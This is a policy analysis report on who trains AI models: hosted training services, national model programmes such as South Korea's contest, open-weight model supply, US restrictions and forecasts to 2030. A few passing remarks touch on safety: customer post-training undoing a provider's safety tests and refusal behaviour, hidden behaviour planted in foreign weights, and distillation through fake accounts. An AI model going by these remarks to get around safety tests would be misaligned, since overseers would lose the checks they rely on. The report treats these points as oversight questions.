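| Who holds the weights | Amazon, for the customer's exclusive use | The customer | Anyone |
| Who can stop the model's use | Amazon and the customer | The customer | Nobody after release |

Nova Forge customers can't be independent trainers, because Amazon always makes the base model. Amazon describes the models customers build with Nova Forge as "optimized variants of Nova". A Mistral customer could become an independent trainer, but it would have to pay for a full pretraining run.

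These services could still increase the number of trainers indirectly, since companies sometimes learn by modifying models and then pretrain their own. Arcee did this, and Cursor modified Kimi before helping to train Grok 4.5. Mistral's customers are more likely to be able to do the same than Amazon's, because they can work alongside Mistral's engineers and keep what they build.

But the services also weaken the reason to pretrain. In 2023 Bloomberg pretrained a model from scratch to get one that was good at financial tasks. A company in the same position today could buy continued pretraining on a much stronger base model for less than the cost of renting chips for BloombergGPT's training run. Nova Forge therefore probably reduces the number of organizations that train models independently.

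### The provider as a point of control

If a few providers host training for hundreds of companies, a safety standard the providers adopt can cover all of those companies. Amazon already decides who may join Nova Forge and can suspend a customer that breaks its rules. Since the training runs on its machines, it could also record how much compute each customer uses and require tests before a model goes into service. A government or standards body would need an agreement with Amazon instead of with Reddit, Sony and every other customer.

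Amazon doesn't yet use all of this power. It tests whether its own frontier models help with weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, according to AWS's *Generative AI development disclosure*. A customer's later training can undo some of what those tests measured. For example, Du and colleagues found that post-training changed the internal direction that governs refusals. Nova Forge customers can check their models against Amazon's safety guidelines, but AWS presents this as optional. Amazon could repeat its tests on every finished model or, at lower cost, only on those of customers that trained heavily or loosened the filters.

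Governments can use the same point of control for other purposes. AWS's terms allow it to access a customer's model to comply with a binding government order. An American order could therefore affect the models that Booking.com, Nomura and Sony, all based outside the United States, built on Nova Forge. The June 2026 order similarly led Anthropic to cut off its customers. The European Space Agency and Singapore's agencies reduce that risk if they run Mistral's tools on their own chips.

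A provider keeps control only while customers are willing to accept it. If Amazon imposed strict tests on Nova Forge alone, some customers would switch to Ergo or Qwen and take the finished weights with them. A standard covering all training on a cloud provider's machines, whoever made the base model, would be harder to avoid. It would still miss organizations that train on their own chips, including some with the most sensitive uses, such as defense laboratories.

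## Why do governments pay for national models, and how many will last?

Governments pay for national models to serve their own languages, protect sensitive data, avoid losing access to foreign models and build up domestic industry. A country can mostly achieve the first two aims by adapting an open-weight model and running it at home. The last two are better reasons to pretrain a model, because a country without its own base models depends on what foreign developers choose to release.

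At least thirteen organizations in South Korea, India, Japan, Europe and the Gulf pretrain models with state support. Perhaps nine of them will still be doing so in 2030. Five have a rich company or government behind them, and the other eight depend on investors or on grants that governments would have to renew.

### Testing the reasons

Governments most often cite language as their reason for funding national models. SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, designed its A.X K1 model to learn in Korean from the start. The company reports in Computer Weekly's *South Korea debuts foundation model in sovereign AI push* that the model needs 33% fewer tokens for Korean text than foreign models do, which makes each answer cheaper. That saving is little evidence that the model understands Korea better.

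In its developers' tests, the Swiss model Apertus translated German into Romansh, a Swiss language with about 60,000 speakers, better than a Llama model of the same size. Commercial developers have little reason to serve so few people. But a country can also add a language to an existing model through continued pretraining. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI gained Javanese and Sundanese that way, starting from models by Meta and Google.

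The security argument for national models usually concerns data. SK Telecom promises clients that their data will stay in South Korea, but a ministry that ran Alibaba's Qwen on its own servers would get the same protection. Pretraining its own model also gives a government control over the training data, so it need not worry that a foreign developer planted hidden behavior. This control has some value because most open-weight developers disclose little about their training data.

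The fear of losing access became more concrete in June 2026, when the American order led Anthropic to cut off its customers. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, expect restrictions to tighten and think that OpenAI and Anthropic may eventually stop selling outside developers access to their most capable models. They also warn that licenses for open-weight models are getting stricter, and that developers who publish weights today may stop. Like a company, a country that holds a copy of Qwen can keep using it if it loses access to closed models, but the copy doesn't guarantee access to future open-weight models.

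Even with its own models, South Korea would depend on Nvidia for chips, because the Korean chip designers Rebellions and FuriosaAI are well behind it. But a supplier can switch off a rented model overnight, while a ban on chip exports would leave the country with the chips and models it already had.

Industrial policy is the hardest reason to test because it depends on whether anyone uses the models. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public agencies to choose a frontier model whenever they can get one (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Ko Byoung-chul of Keimyung University wants the government to become the first customer of Korean AI companies so that they can show other buyers a record of sales (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*).

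South Korea's 2027 budget proposal included 250 billion won (about $185 million) for a public chatbot service that runs on Korean models, according to *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026). Officials expect to rent about 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips with the money and serve ten million people a day. The state would therefore pay for much of the demand as well as the training.

### South Korea's contest

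South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT announced a contest to build a national model in June 2025. Fifteen consortia applied, and in August the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. The programme had a budget of about 530 billion won, or roughly $390 million. The ministry planned to review the teams every six months, drop the weakest each time and give more chips to the rest until two remained.

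In the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 H100s from SK Telecom and Naver and gave them to the other three teams. It also spent about $45 million on data that all the teams could use, mostly books, news articles and broadcasts. The target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026).

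The first review, in January 2026, removed two teams instead of one. NC AI came last. Naver scored well enough to continue, but the ministry disqualified it for using parts of Alibaba's Qwen. The ministry then held a second selection and added Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than thirty staff. In August it cut Motif and kept LG, SK Telecom and Upstage. It will choose the final two in February 2027.

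### What counts as trained from scratch

The Qwen parts in Naver's model were encoders, separate networks that turn images and sound into numbers that the language model can process. Naver had pretrained the language model on its own. According to Kan and colleagues, the rules were unclear when the teams submitted their models. The ministry decided only afterwards that teams could copy a foreign design but had to train every component, including encoders, from newly initialized weights. Naver replied that it had its own encoders and could swap them in at any time, but the ministry refused to reinstate the company.

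Naver meets the usual definition of an independent trainer, but the ministry applied a stricter test. There is a case for the stricter test, since a government that fears hidden behavior in foreign weights has reason to worry about encoders too. The ministry announced it after the teams had submitted their models, which was harder to defend.

Upstage faced a more serious accusation in January 2026, when the head of another Korean AI company claimed that it had derived its model from one by the Chinese company Zhipu. His evidence was that some small groups of parameters, which rescale the signals between layers, were nearly identical in the two models. Upstage showed its training logs and intermediate checkpoints at a public session, and the accuser apologized. Models with no common origin can have similar values in those parameters, so records from the training run are much better evidence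 than a comparison of finished weights.

Upstage became an independent trainer during the contest. Its first widely used model, Solar 10.7B from 2023, had started from Mistral's weights. LG, SK Telecom and Naver had all pretrained language models before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so the contest supported their work but did not add them to the count of independent trainers.

### SK Telecom's A.X K1

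A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters and uses 33 billion of them on each token. A group of eight organizations led by SK Telecom trained it on about 10 trillion tokens, using 1,000 chips over four months. By the rule of thumb, that took about 2×10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold for a large base model. Renting H100s for the run would cost about $3.8 million at $2.74 per chip-hour. SK Telecom used its own chips, although the government was paying it to supply chips to its competitors.

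SK Telecom reported that A.X K1 scored 89.8 on a competition mathematics test, compared with 88.4 for DeepSeek-V3.1, and that it also did better in coding. DeepSeek-V3.1 was several months old when A.X K1 appeared, so these results put A.X K1 close to the open-weight models of mid-2025.

SK Telecom plans to use A.X K1 mainly as a teacher for models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, which would learn from its outputs and cost less to run. It released the weights under a license that allows commercial use, so other Korean companies can do the same. More than twenty organizations have shown interest in using or testing the model. But the ones Computer Weekly names are all SK companies or research foundations connected with the group, so they are weak evidence of demand from outside the group.

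For the second review, SK Telecom built A.X K2, a model with 688 billion parameters. It averaged 32.2 percentage points higher than A.X K1 across 14 benchmarks, according to 안 and 서 (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*.

### How the survivors score

The latest official comparison is from August 2026, because the third review has not finished. That comparison included the Intelligence Index, which the research firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks.

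| Team | Model | Intelligence Index, August 2026 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | In the third round |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | In the third round |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | In the third round |

Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and was the best model from outside the United States and China, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). Kan and colleagues estimate that the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million. Motif 3's developers had raised only $17 million and had 768 B200 chips.

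Motif lost because of how the ministry combined the scores. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert reviews for 35 and user tests for 25. The Intelligence Index made up 25 of the benchmark points, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index shrank to four. The best and worst teams were 2.4 points apart in the expert reviews and 5 points apart in the user tests. Kan and colleagues report that Motif came last in both, so it could have lost more there than the four points it had gained.

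LG received the highest marks from the ten outside experts and from 185 members of the public, while SK Telecom did best with 49 heads of AI start-ups, according to *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026). Upstage advanced without coming first in any of the five published categories. The user tests were not blind, so LG and SK Telecom may have benefited from their famous names.

The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to check whether Motif had trained its model to do well on the benchmarks, which might have justified the result. The firm found no sign of systematic memorization, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026). The ministry explained the result by saying that the other models were easier to put to use. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif asked for the detailed scores and the reasons behind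 them. Days after the decision, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, questioned whether an evaluation system designed a year and a half earlier was still valid.

The eliminated teams lost their chips but did not necessarily stop working. Naver and LG are competing against SK Telecom and Upstage to build a state-funded cybersecurity model, according to 최 (2026), in *막오른 '보안 특화 AI' 경쟁⋯네이버클라우드·LG CNS vs SKT·업스테이지 '2파전'*. Motif is in a weaker position, and Kan and colleagues warn that it may have to move abroad to find money and chips.

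### A second, much larger programme

In October 2026 the ministry announced a separate project to build a frontier model. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) describes a plan for 4.7 trillion won of public investment, with 3.9 trillion for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion for training data. The government would buy shares in companies instead of giving them grants, and the companies would have to match its investment. On December 2 the National Assembly passed the 2027 budget, which includes 4.6 trillion won (about $3.4 billion) for chips, data and researchers to build a top model.

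The new chips could bring South Korea to the frontier, going by published figures. Even if each one were only as fast as a B200, 10,000 of them could complete a training run of 5×10^25 FLOP in about two months. But if the frontier has since risen to about 4×10^26 FLOP, as the growth in compute suggests, the same chips would need more than sixteen months. Rubin chips are faster than B200s, which would shorten the run, but the leading American companies are buying them too.

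The budget is 8.7 times that of the original contest, which was announced eighteen months earlier. If frontier training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, they would have risen about 6.5-fold over that time, so South Korea has kept pace so far. To keep pace the following year, it would have to spend about 16 trillion won, more than half of the ministry's 2027 budget. The chips will remain useful for several years, so the government could spend less and still train good models, but it would fall a little further behind the frontier each year.

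Companies in the contest told the ministry that they could compete at the frontier only by pooling resources, and one option is a joint company. South Korea would then have one frontier developer at most, and some partners might stop pretraining their own models. *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI* (Jie, 2026) reports that applicants don't have to come from the original contest, so Naver and Motif have another chance. The contest's two finalists will each get 1,000 chips through 2027 and can either join the frontier project or focus on models for particular industries.

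Political support could also weaken. In October a lawmaker demanded records of how the government had decided on the frontier project. Bae answered that he had proposed it himself, that it was still at the "ideation" stage and that some minutes had not been written up, according to *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"* (서, 2026). President Lee Jae-myung, who supports the spending, can serve only one term, which ends in 2030.

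### Programmes elsewhere

Few other governments have budgets that large. The last column below divides each budget by $95 million, the cost of renting chips for a training run at the published frontier threshold. This overstates how many runs each budget could fund, since budgets also have to cover staff, data and experiments.

| Programme | Base model | Largest model (parameters) | Public money | Main use | Frontier runs it could rent |
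|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, contest | From scratch | 688 billion | $390 million | Company products, public chatbot | 4 |
| South Korea, frontier project | Not yet decided | None yet | $3.4 billion | Security and research, planned | 36 |
| India, Sarvam | From scratch, earlier Mistral | 105 billion | About $11 million in chip subsidies | Chat and voice in Indian languages | 0.1 |
| India, BharatGen | From scratch | 17 billion | About $135 million | Public services and research | 1.4 |
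| Switzerland, Apertus | From scratch | 70 billion | About $25 million, plus supercomputer time | Research and business | 0.3 |
| UAE, Falcon | From scratch | 180 billion | Not published | Open research models | Unknown |
| Saudi Arabia, ALLaM | Both | 70 billion, adapted from Llama | Not published | Arabic chat service | Unknown |
| Japan, first round of GENIAC | Both | 172 billion | About $55 million | Company products and research | 0.6 |
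| Indonesia, Sahabat-AI | Llama and Gemma | 70 billion | Mostly company money | Chat in Indonesian and regional languages | None |
| Europe, OpenEuroLLM | From scratch | In development | About $43 million, around half from the EU | Open models for European languages | 0.5 |

India supports two different kinds of model developer. Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, got the use of 4,096 H100s from the government's pool. It pretrained its 105-billion-parameter model on about 12 trillion tokens, using roughly 10 billion parameters per token, so pretraining took about 7×10^23 FLOP. BharatGen, a group of universities led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, has received far more money but released much smaller models. It says it aims to build a model of up to a trillion parameters.

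Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing center released the Apertus model in September 2025. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages and published the data recipe along with the weights. Training took about 6×10^24 FLOP, more than half the compute for a large base model and three times that for A.X K1. Switzerland could do this on a small budget because it already owned the supercomputer.

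In the Gulf, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B in 2023 with about 4×10^24 FLOP, but its later models have been much smaller. Saudi Arabia's data authority pretrained one version of ALLaM, with 7 billion parameters, from scratch and adapted the others, with up to 70 billion, from Llama 2. The state-owned company Humain now develops ALLaM. Aramco, already counted among large trainers, is separate from that work.

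Japan's industry ministry started GENIAC in 2024 to pay for computing. The National Institute of Informatics used it to pretrain a model with 172 billion parameters, and the company Preferred Networks pretrained one with 100 billion. Rakuten, an online retailer, also received support, and in March 2026 it released a model with about 700 billion parameters. Users soon found signs in its files that it was based on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, so public money for a national model can pay for adapting a foreign one.

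Indonesia's Sahabat-AI is a national model only in a loose sense, because the telecoms company Indosat and the technology company GoTo paid for most of it, with government encouragement. OpenEuroLLM brings together twenty universities, companies and computing centers, and its funding runs until early 2028. A smaller European group has already trained a 22-billion-parameter model, EuroLLM, from scratch, and it covers all the official EU languages.

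### Programmes that changed course

Two early programmes switched from pretraining their own base models to building on other developers' models. Singapore committed S$70 million to language models for Southeast Asia in 2023, and its SEA-LION team first pretrained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The team then moved to continued pretraining of Llama and Gemma, and in late 2025 added a version built on Qwen. In Finland, Silo AI and the University of Turku pretrained Poro, a 34-billion-parameter model for Finnish and English, but built its successor on Llama 3.1.

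Both teams wanted good models for languages with little text online, and adding Finnish or Thai to a strong open base model costs much less than training a weaker one from scratch.

Other developers have moved from adapting foreign models to pretraining their own. Sarvam adapted Mistral Small for its 2025 model, and Upstage's early models also used foreign weights. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University built K2 Think on Qwen in September 2025, then pretrained its own base models for later versions. All three had access to far more computing than the Singaporean or Finnish teams did. Criticism of the earlier adaptations probably also mattered, at least for Sarvam, whose Mistral-based model had disappointed Indian commentators who expected a domestic one.

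### Which trainers will last

The thirteen independent trainers with state support are:

- LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage in South Korea
- Sarvam and BharatGen in India
- the Swiss team behind Apertus
- the Technology Innovation Institute and Mohamed bin Zayed University in Abu Dhabi
- Humain in Saudi Arabia
- the National Institute of Informatics and Preferred Networks in Japan
- the EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM groups in Europe

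Including Sahabat-AI, SEA-LION and Rakuten's recent work would add organizations that modify existing models. Some of the thirteen train models with less than 10^23 FLOP, so a count of small base models would not include them all.

LG and SK Telecom can pay for pretraining with money from their other businesses, and the three Gulf organizations have governments rich enough to fund it for as long as they want. All five could still switch to an open base model, but a single budget cut is unlikely to force them to.

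The two private start-ups most closely tied to national programmes, Upstage and Sarvam, need investors or customers as well as publicly funded chips. Japan's Preferred Networks has a broader business. Japanese newspapers reported in late 2025 that the government planned to spend about 1 trillion yen (over $6 billion) on domestic models over five years. If it spends that much, Japan will be the second country, after South Korea, with a budget large enough for frontier training runs.

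BharatGen, OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM depend most on a single funding decision. India approved its five-year AI programme in 2024, so BharatGen will need new money around 2029, and OpenEuroLLM will need it a year earlier. The Swiss team and Japan's informatics institute have steadier support because both work with public supercomputers that will keep running even if no one trains language models on them.

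If half of the eight less secure trainers keep going, nine of the thirteen will still pretrain in 2030. The estimate could easily be off by three in either direction. Singapore and Finland stopped within about two years, and open-weight models have improved greatly since, which makes stopping more attractive. But the American order of June 2026 gave every government a new reason to continue.

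## Do open-weight models replace trainers or create them?

Open-weight models lead to many more organizations modifying existing models and probably fewer training their own from scratch. They let thousands of organizations fine-tune a model or continue its pretraining, but they also remove the usual commercial reason to pretrain from scratch, which is to get a capable model at a reasonable price.

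This depends on a small group of developers, most of them Chinese, continuing to publish strong base models. If they stopped, some organizations that modify these models would have a reason to pretrain their own, but most would probably switch to another supplier.

### What a free base model is worth

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's Composer 2, took about 5.8×10^24 FLOP to train. Renting H100s for that run at $2.74 an hour would cost about $11 million, but developing such a model costs much more. Arcee spent about $20 million on its Trinity models, roughly eight times what the chips for its largest run would cost at that price. At the same ratio, a new developer would spend about $90 million to build an equivalent of Kimi K2.5. By this rough estimate, that is the expense a company avoids by starting from published weights.

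| Rung | Main effect of free base models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frontier training | Small, as long as the leaders stay ahead | OpenAI and Anthropic still sell closed models |
| 5. Large base model | Discourage developers that live by selling access | Nvidia can publish its models because it sells chips |
| 4. Small base model | Replace trainers that only want a useful model | SEA-LION moved to Llama, Gemma and Qwen |
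| 3. Continued pretraining | Make it possible | Thomson Reuters started from Qwen |
| 2. Light fine-tuning | Make it much cheaper and more flexible | Harvey started from Kimi K3 |
| 1. Prompting or retrieval | Lower the price of renting | Lindy moved its traffic to DeepSeek |

The remaining trainers on rung 4 mostly want something they can't get from a downloaded model, such as control over the training data, national independence or research experience. That is why so many are universities and public institutes.

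Modifying an open-weight model can also be a step toward pretraining, as it was for Arcee, Upstage, Sarvam and the K2 Team. But the Singaporean and Finnish teams, Databricks and ServiceNow gave up on their own base models. Four cases in each direction are too few to say which path is more common.

### How far open models trail closed ones

A newly pretrained model has to beat the best free one to attract customers on quality, so the gap between open and closed models matters for how many organizations train their own. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap with Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which scores models from different years on one scale. For each open model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

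On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The gap on this measure grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. Moonshot had been selling access to the model for 12 days by then, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026).

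Open-weight models have trailed closed models by varying amounts at release, with no clear trend. Raschka puts the lag at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average lag of about three months in October 2025, measured on Epoch's own index. The lag has averaged four months, or eight points, since January 2026, according to Epoch AI data from May.

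*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail closed ones by eight to ten months on benchmarks whose questions are secret and by four to six months on public ones. One likely reason is that open developers train more heavily on material similar to the public tests. A company choosing an open base model for unusual work may therefore find it weaker than its published scores suggest.

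The gap also seems to be larger in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest open model on its combined cybersecurity score, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found a smaller gap for two earlier models. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them, while the gap through most of 2025 was six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, still judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

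All these figures compare models that the public can use. The leading labs have stronger unreleased models, so open models are further behind the labs' best than these figures show.

If a company is willing to use any open model, one it pretrains itself will be better only if it is less than about three months behind the frontier. For a company that rules out Chinese models, the limit is about six months. A ban on Chinese models would therefore let American trainers be further behind the frontier and still beat the open alternative, because their models would compete with Ergo instead of Kimi.

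### Who supplies the base models

Many organizations publish base models, but the people and organizations that modify them use only a few. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes ten new designs from January and February 2026, by developers including Arcee, Cohere, MiniMax and Ant Group. Adoption, however, is "brutally concentrated", according to Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert.

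Alibaba is the largest supplier, with roughly 150,000 derivatives of its models on Hugging Face. According to The Decoder, a Stanford brief found that 63% of the new derivative models uploaded in September 2025 were based on Chinese models. Chinese developers also had a slightly larger share of downloads than American ones over the preceding year, at 17.1% compared with 15.8%, according to Longpre and colleagues. Downloads are a weaker measure than derivatives, because automated systems can download the same model repeatedly.

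Usage data from 2026 suggests that the Chinese lead has lasted. OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in August had open weights, and that Chinese developers made seven of the eight. OpenRouter's customers like to choose between models, so the Chinese share is probably lower among businesses in general.

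Companies that run a downloaded model themselves don't appear in OpenRouter's data. The food delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and paid none of the developers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb uses customized Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. But it told Reuters that its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

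Moonshot has a practical reason to give its weights away, because other companies can then serve the customers it lacks the chips to serve. Krywko explains that it stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after presenting Kimi K3 because it couldn't meet demand. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, sees a government strategy behind the releases and finds that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidized computing. If the committees are right, the supply of free models depends partly on Beijing's budget, as well as on whether the companies can make money from them.

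### How the supply could stop

Developers can stop publishing the weights of their best models. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed, and Meta did the same with Muse Spark in 2026 after years of publishing Llama. Many modifiers had built on Llama, and most of them seem to have moved to Qwen, Kimi or other open models instead of starting to pretrain. Modifiers would probably switch in the same way if one Chinese developer stopped publishing, but not if all of them did.

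Developers can also publish weights on stricter terms, as Moonshot did when it required a separate agreement from some large users of Kimi K3. DeepSeek raised the price of output tokens 2.3- to 4.6-fold in August 2026, according to Mozilla, but price increases matter less than stricter terms because customers can run a model with published weights elsewhere.

A third possible cause is the Chinese government, which has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

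A company could keep using a model it had already downloaded, but a model built on Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about 15 months behind the frontier after a year without improvements. Post-training can slow that decline. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro is itself a post-trained version of Kimi K3. At release, it trailed the frontier by a month less than Kimi K3 had. Z.ai wrote that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). A company that modifies open models could therefore keep a frozen base model competitive for some months if it had enough chips and skill, though most such companies have far less of both than Moonshot or Z.ai.

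### What Washington has restricted

The United States has not banned Chinese open-weight models. By June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Officials had not listed DeepSeek by mid-October. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes alternatives that officials were considering in July, including limits on government purchases and official cybersecurity warnings.

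It is unclear how much effect adding a developer to the Entity List would have. The list mainly restricts what American companies can supply to a listed firm. Z.ai is already on it, and Harvey still post-trained Z.ai's GLM-5.2. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, so export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

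Access to chips is one such chokepoint. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued a rule, effective immediately, on Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. Overseas data centers that serve companies in China must now identify their end users, and chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries need additional licenses, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. This rule could reduce the supply of new base models more than any other measure adopted so far, because it affects training rather than downloads.

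American companies are also making it harder to copy their models. Federal investigators have found that Chinese developers used fake accounts to collect answers from American models and train on them, a practice called distillation. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic says its new defenses cut the reasoning text that can be extracted this way by 90% to 99%. If distillation explains much of China's progress, the gap between open and closed models should widen in 2027.

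Other restrictions apply to government work. Since June 30, the Pentagon has been unable to sign contracts directly with Alibaba or Baidu, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). A House bill introduced in October would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. Zhou also describes a section of the Senate's annual defense bill that would keep models from ten Chinese developers out of the Defense Department.

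That section would cover derivative models, including those made by fine-tuning or distillation. As drafted in October, it would apply to Tenet and Composer 2 if the Pentagon wanted to use them. It might also apply to an independent trainer that had pretrained on large amounts of text generated by Qwen. For companies that sell to the government, who made the base model would then have legal consequences.

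Some officials would rather discourage the use of Chinese models than prohibit it. The Jerusalem Post cites a November Reuters report that the administration was considering making companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. The House committees proposed an American programme to build open-weight models and an "AI bill of materials" that would identify the models inside a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

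In July, Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter supporting open weights (James, 2026). The head of a lobby group for start-ups called a ban on open-weight models "an existential threat to hundreds of companies" (*Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*, 2026).

### Did the fear of a ban create trainers?

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in June 2026 that fear of a ban on Chinese models was pushing successful start-ups to pretrain their own models. The idea is plausible, but there is little public evidence that training runs followed.

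Reflection AI, an American start-up, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in early October, but it had announced its plan to build open models a year earlier, before the debate about a ban. Ramp was still only considering a first model in September. Cursor helped train Grok 4.5 after its use of Kimi prompted a House inquiry in April, but its deal with SpaceX is enough to explain its involvement. A few weeks after the July debate, Harvey moved in the opposite direction and released Tenet, which is built on Kimi K3.

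Six months is too short to settle the question, because a start-up that decided in June to pretrain would first have to hire staff, rent chips and run experiments, and might not release a model until 2027.

A simple calculation suggests that few companies would make that decision. Suppose a company sees a probability q that it will lose access to Chinese models in a given year, that losing access would cost it L dollars, and that pretraining would cost C dollars a year. Pretraining as insurance makes sense if:

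q × L > C

With a one-in-five chance of a ban and a cost of $90 million a year, L would have to be more than $450 million. Harvey's annual revenue was only a little over $350 million in mid-2026. Only the largest start-ups could lose that much, which fits Patel's description of them as successful.

Switching to another open model makes the loss much smaller. DoorDash told the House committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately and that only one, embedded in a larger system, would take about six months. Ergo gives American companies a replacement that is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ergo has been available only since December 1, so the fear Patel described was more reasonable in June than it is now.

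A company with federal customers has a stronger reason to act, since the proposed rules would affect its sales even if it could still download Chinese models. But it could comply by starting from Ergo, Beam or Trinity instead of pretraining its own model.

### Pooled pretraining

Companies that want an American or European base model can also share the work of training one. Nvidia announced the Nemotron Coalition in March 2026 with eight members: Black Forest Labs, Cursor, LangChain, Mistral, Perplexity, Reflection AI, Sarvam and Thinking Machines. Nvidia and Mistral planned to pretrain the first model together on Nvidia's cloud, while members contributed data, tests and expertise. Nvidia said it would publish the model and base its Nemotron 4 models on it.

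If each of the nine companies built its own equivalent of Kimi K2.5, they would spend about $800 million in total, using the earlier estimate of $90 million per model. If they split the cost of one shared model equally, each would pay $10 million. Nvidia can justify paying more than that because it sells more chips when more companies run open models, as Zhou points out.

The coalition's first model would add no independent trainers, because Nvidia and Mistral already pretrain their own models. It would also replace fewer training runs than the coalition's membership suggests, because Reflection and Sarvam pretrain language models anyway, Black Forest Labs makes image models, and LangChain sells software for building AI agents. Cursor, Perplexity and Thinking Machines were the members most likely to have pretrained a language model because they had no good American one to build on, and Cursor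 now has access to SpaceX's models.

One Nemotron model could raise a count of trainers. Under the method of Rahman and colleagues, it could add several organizations to the list of developers, though only Nvidia and Mistral would have trained it.

Pooling works best for companies that compete on something other than the base model. Every member gets the same weights, and so does every competitor once Nvidia publishes them, so members have to get any advantage from their own data and post-training. A company that thinks the advantage comes from pretraining has reason to keep its best work out of the pool.

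## How many organizations will train their own models by 2030?

In 2030, about six organizations will probably train frontier models and roughly 30 will train large base models. About 170 will train at least a small base model, and perhaps 15,000 will modify models that someone else made.

Nobody appears to have published a forecast of how many organizations will train their own models. The two main forecasts, both from spring 2025, predict how many models will exceed a given amount of training compute. Their predictions for 10^25 FLOP seem accurate so far, but those for 10^26 FLOP look too high. Estimating the number of organizations from the number of models adds more uncertainty, because the leading companies each release several models a year.

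### Two forecasts of model numbers

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects how much compute the world will use for AI each year to 2028, estimates the share that goes to training, and divides that share among models of different sizes. For the growth of compute and the training share, it draws on AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which was written for a scenario of very fast AI progress.

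| Threshold | End of 2026, median | End of 2028, median | End of 2028, 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
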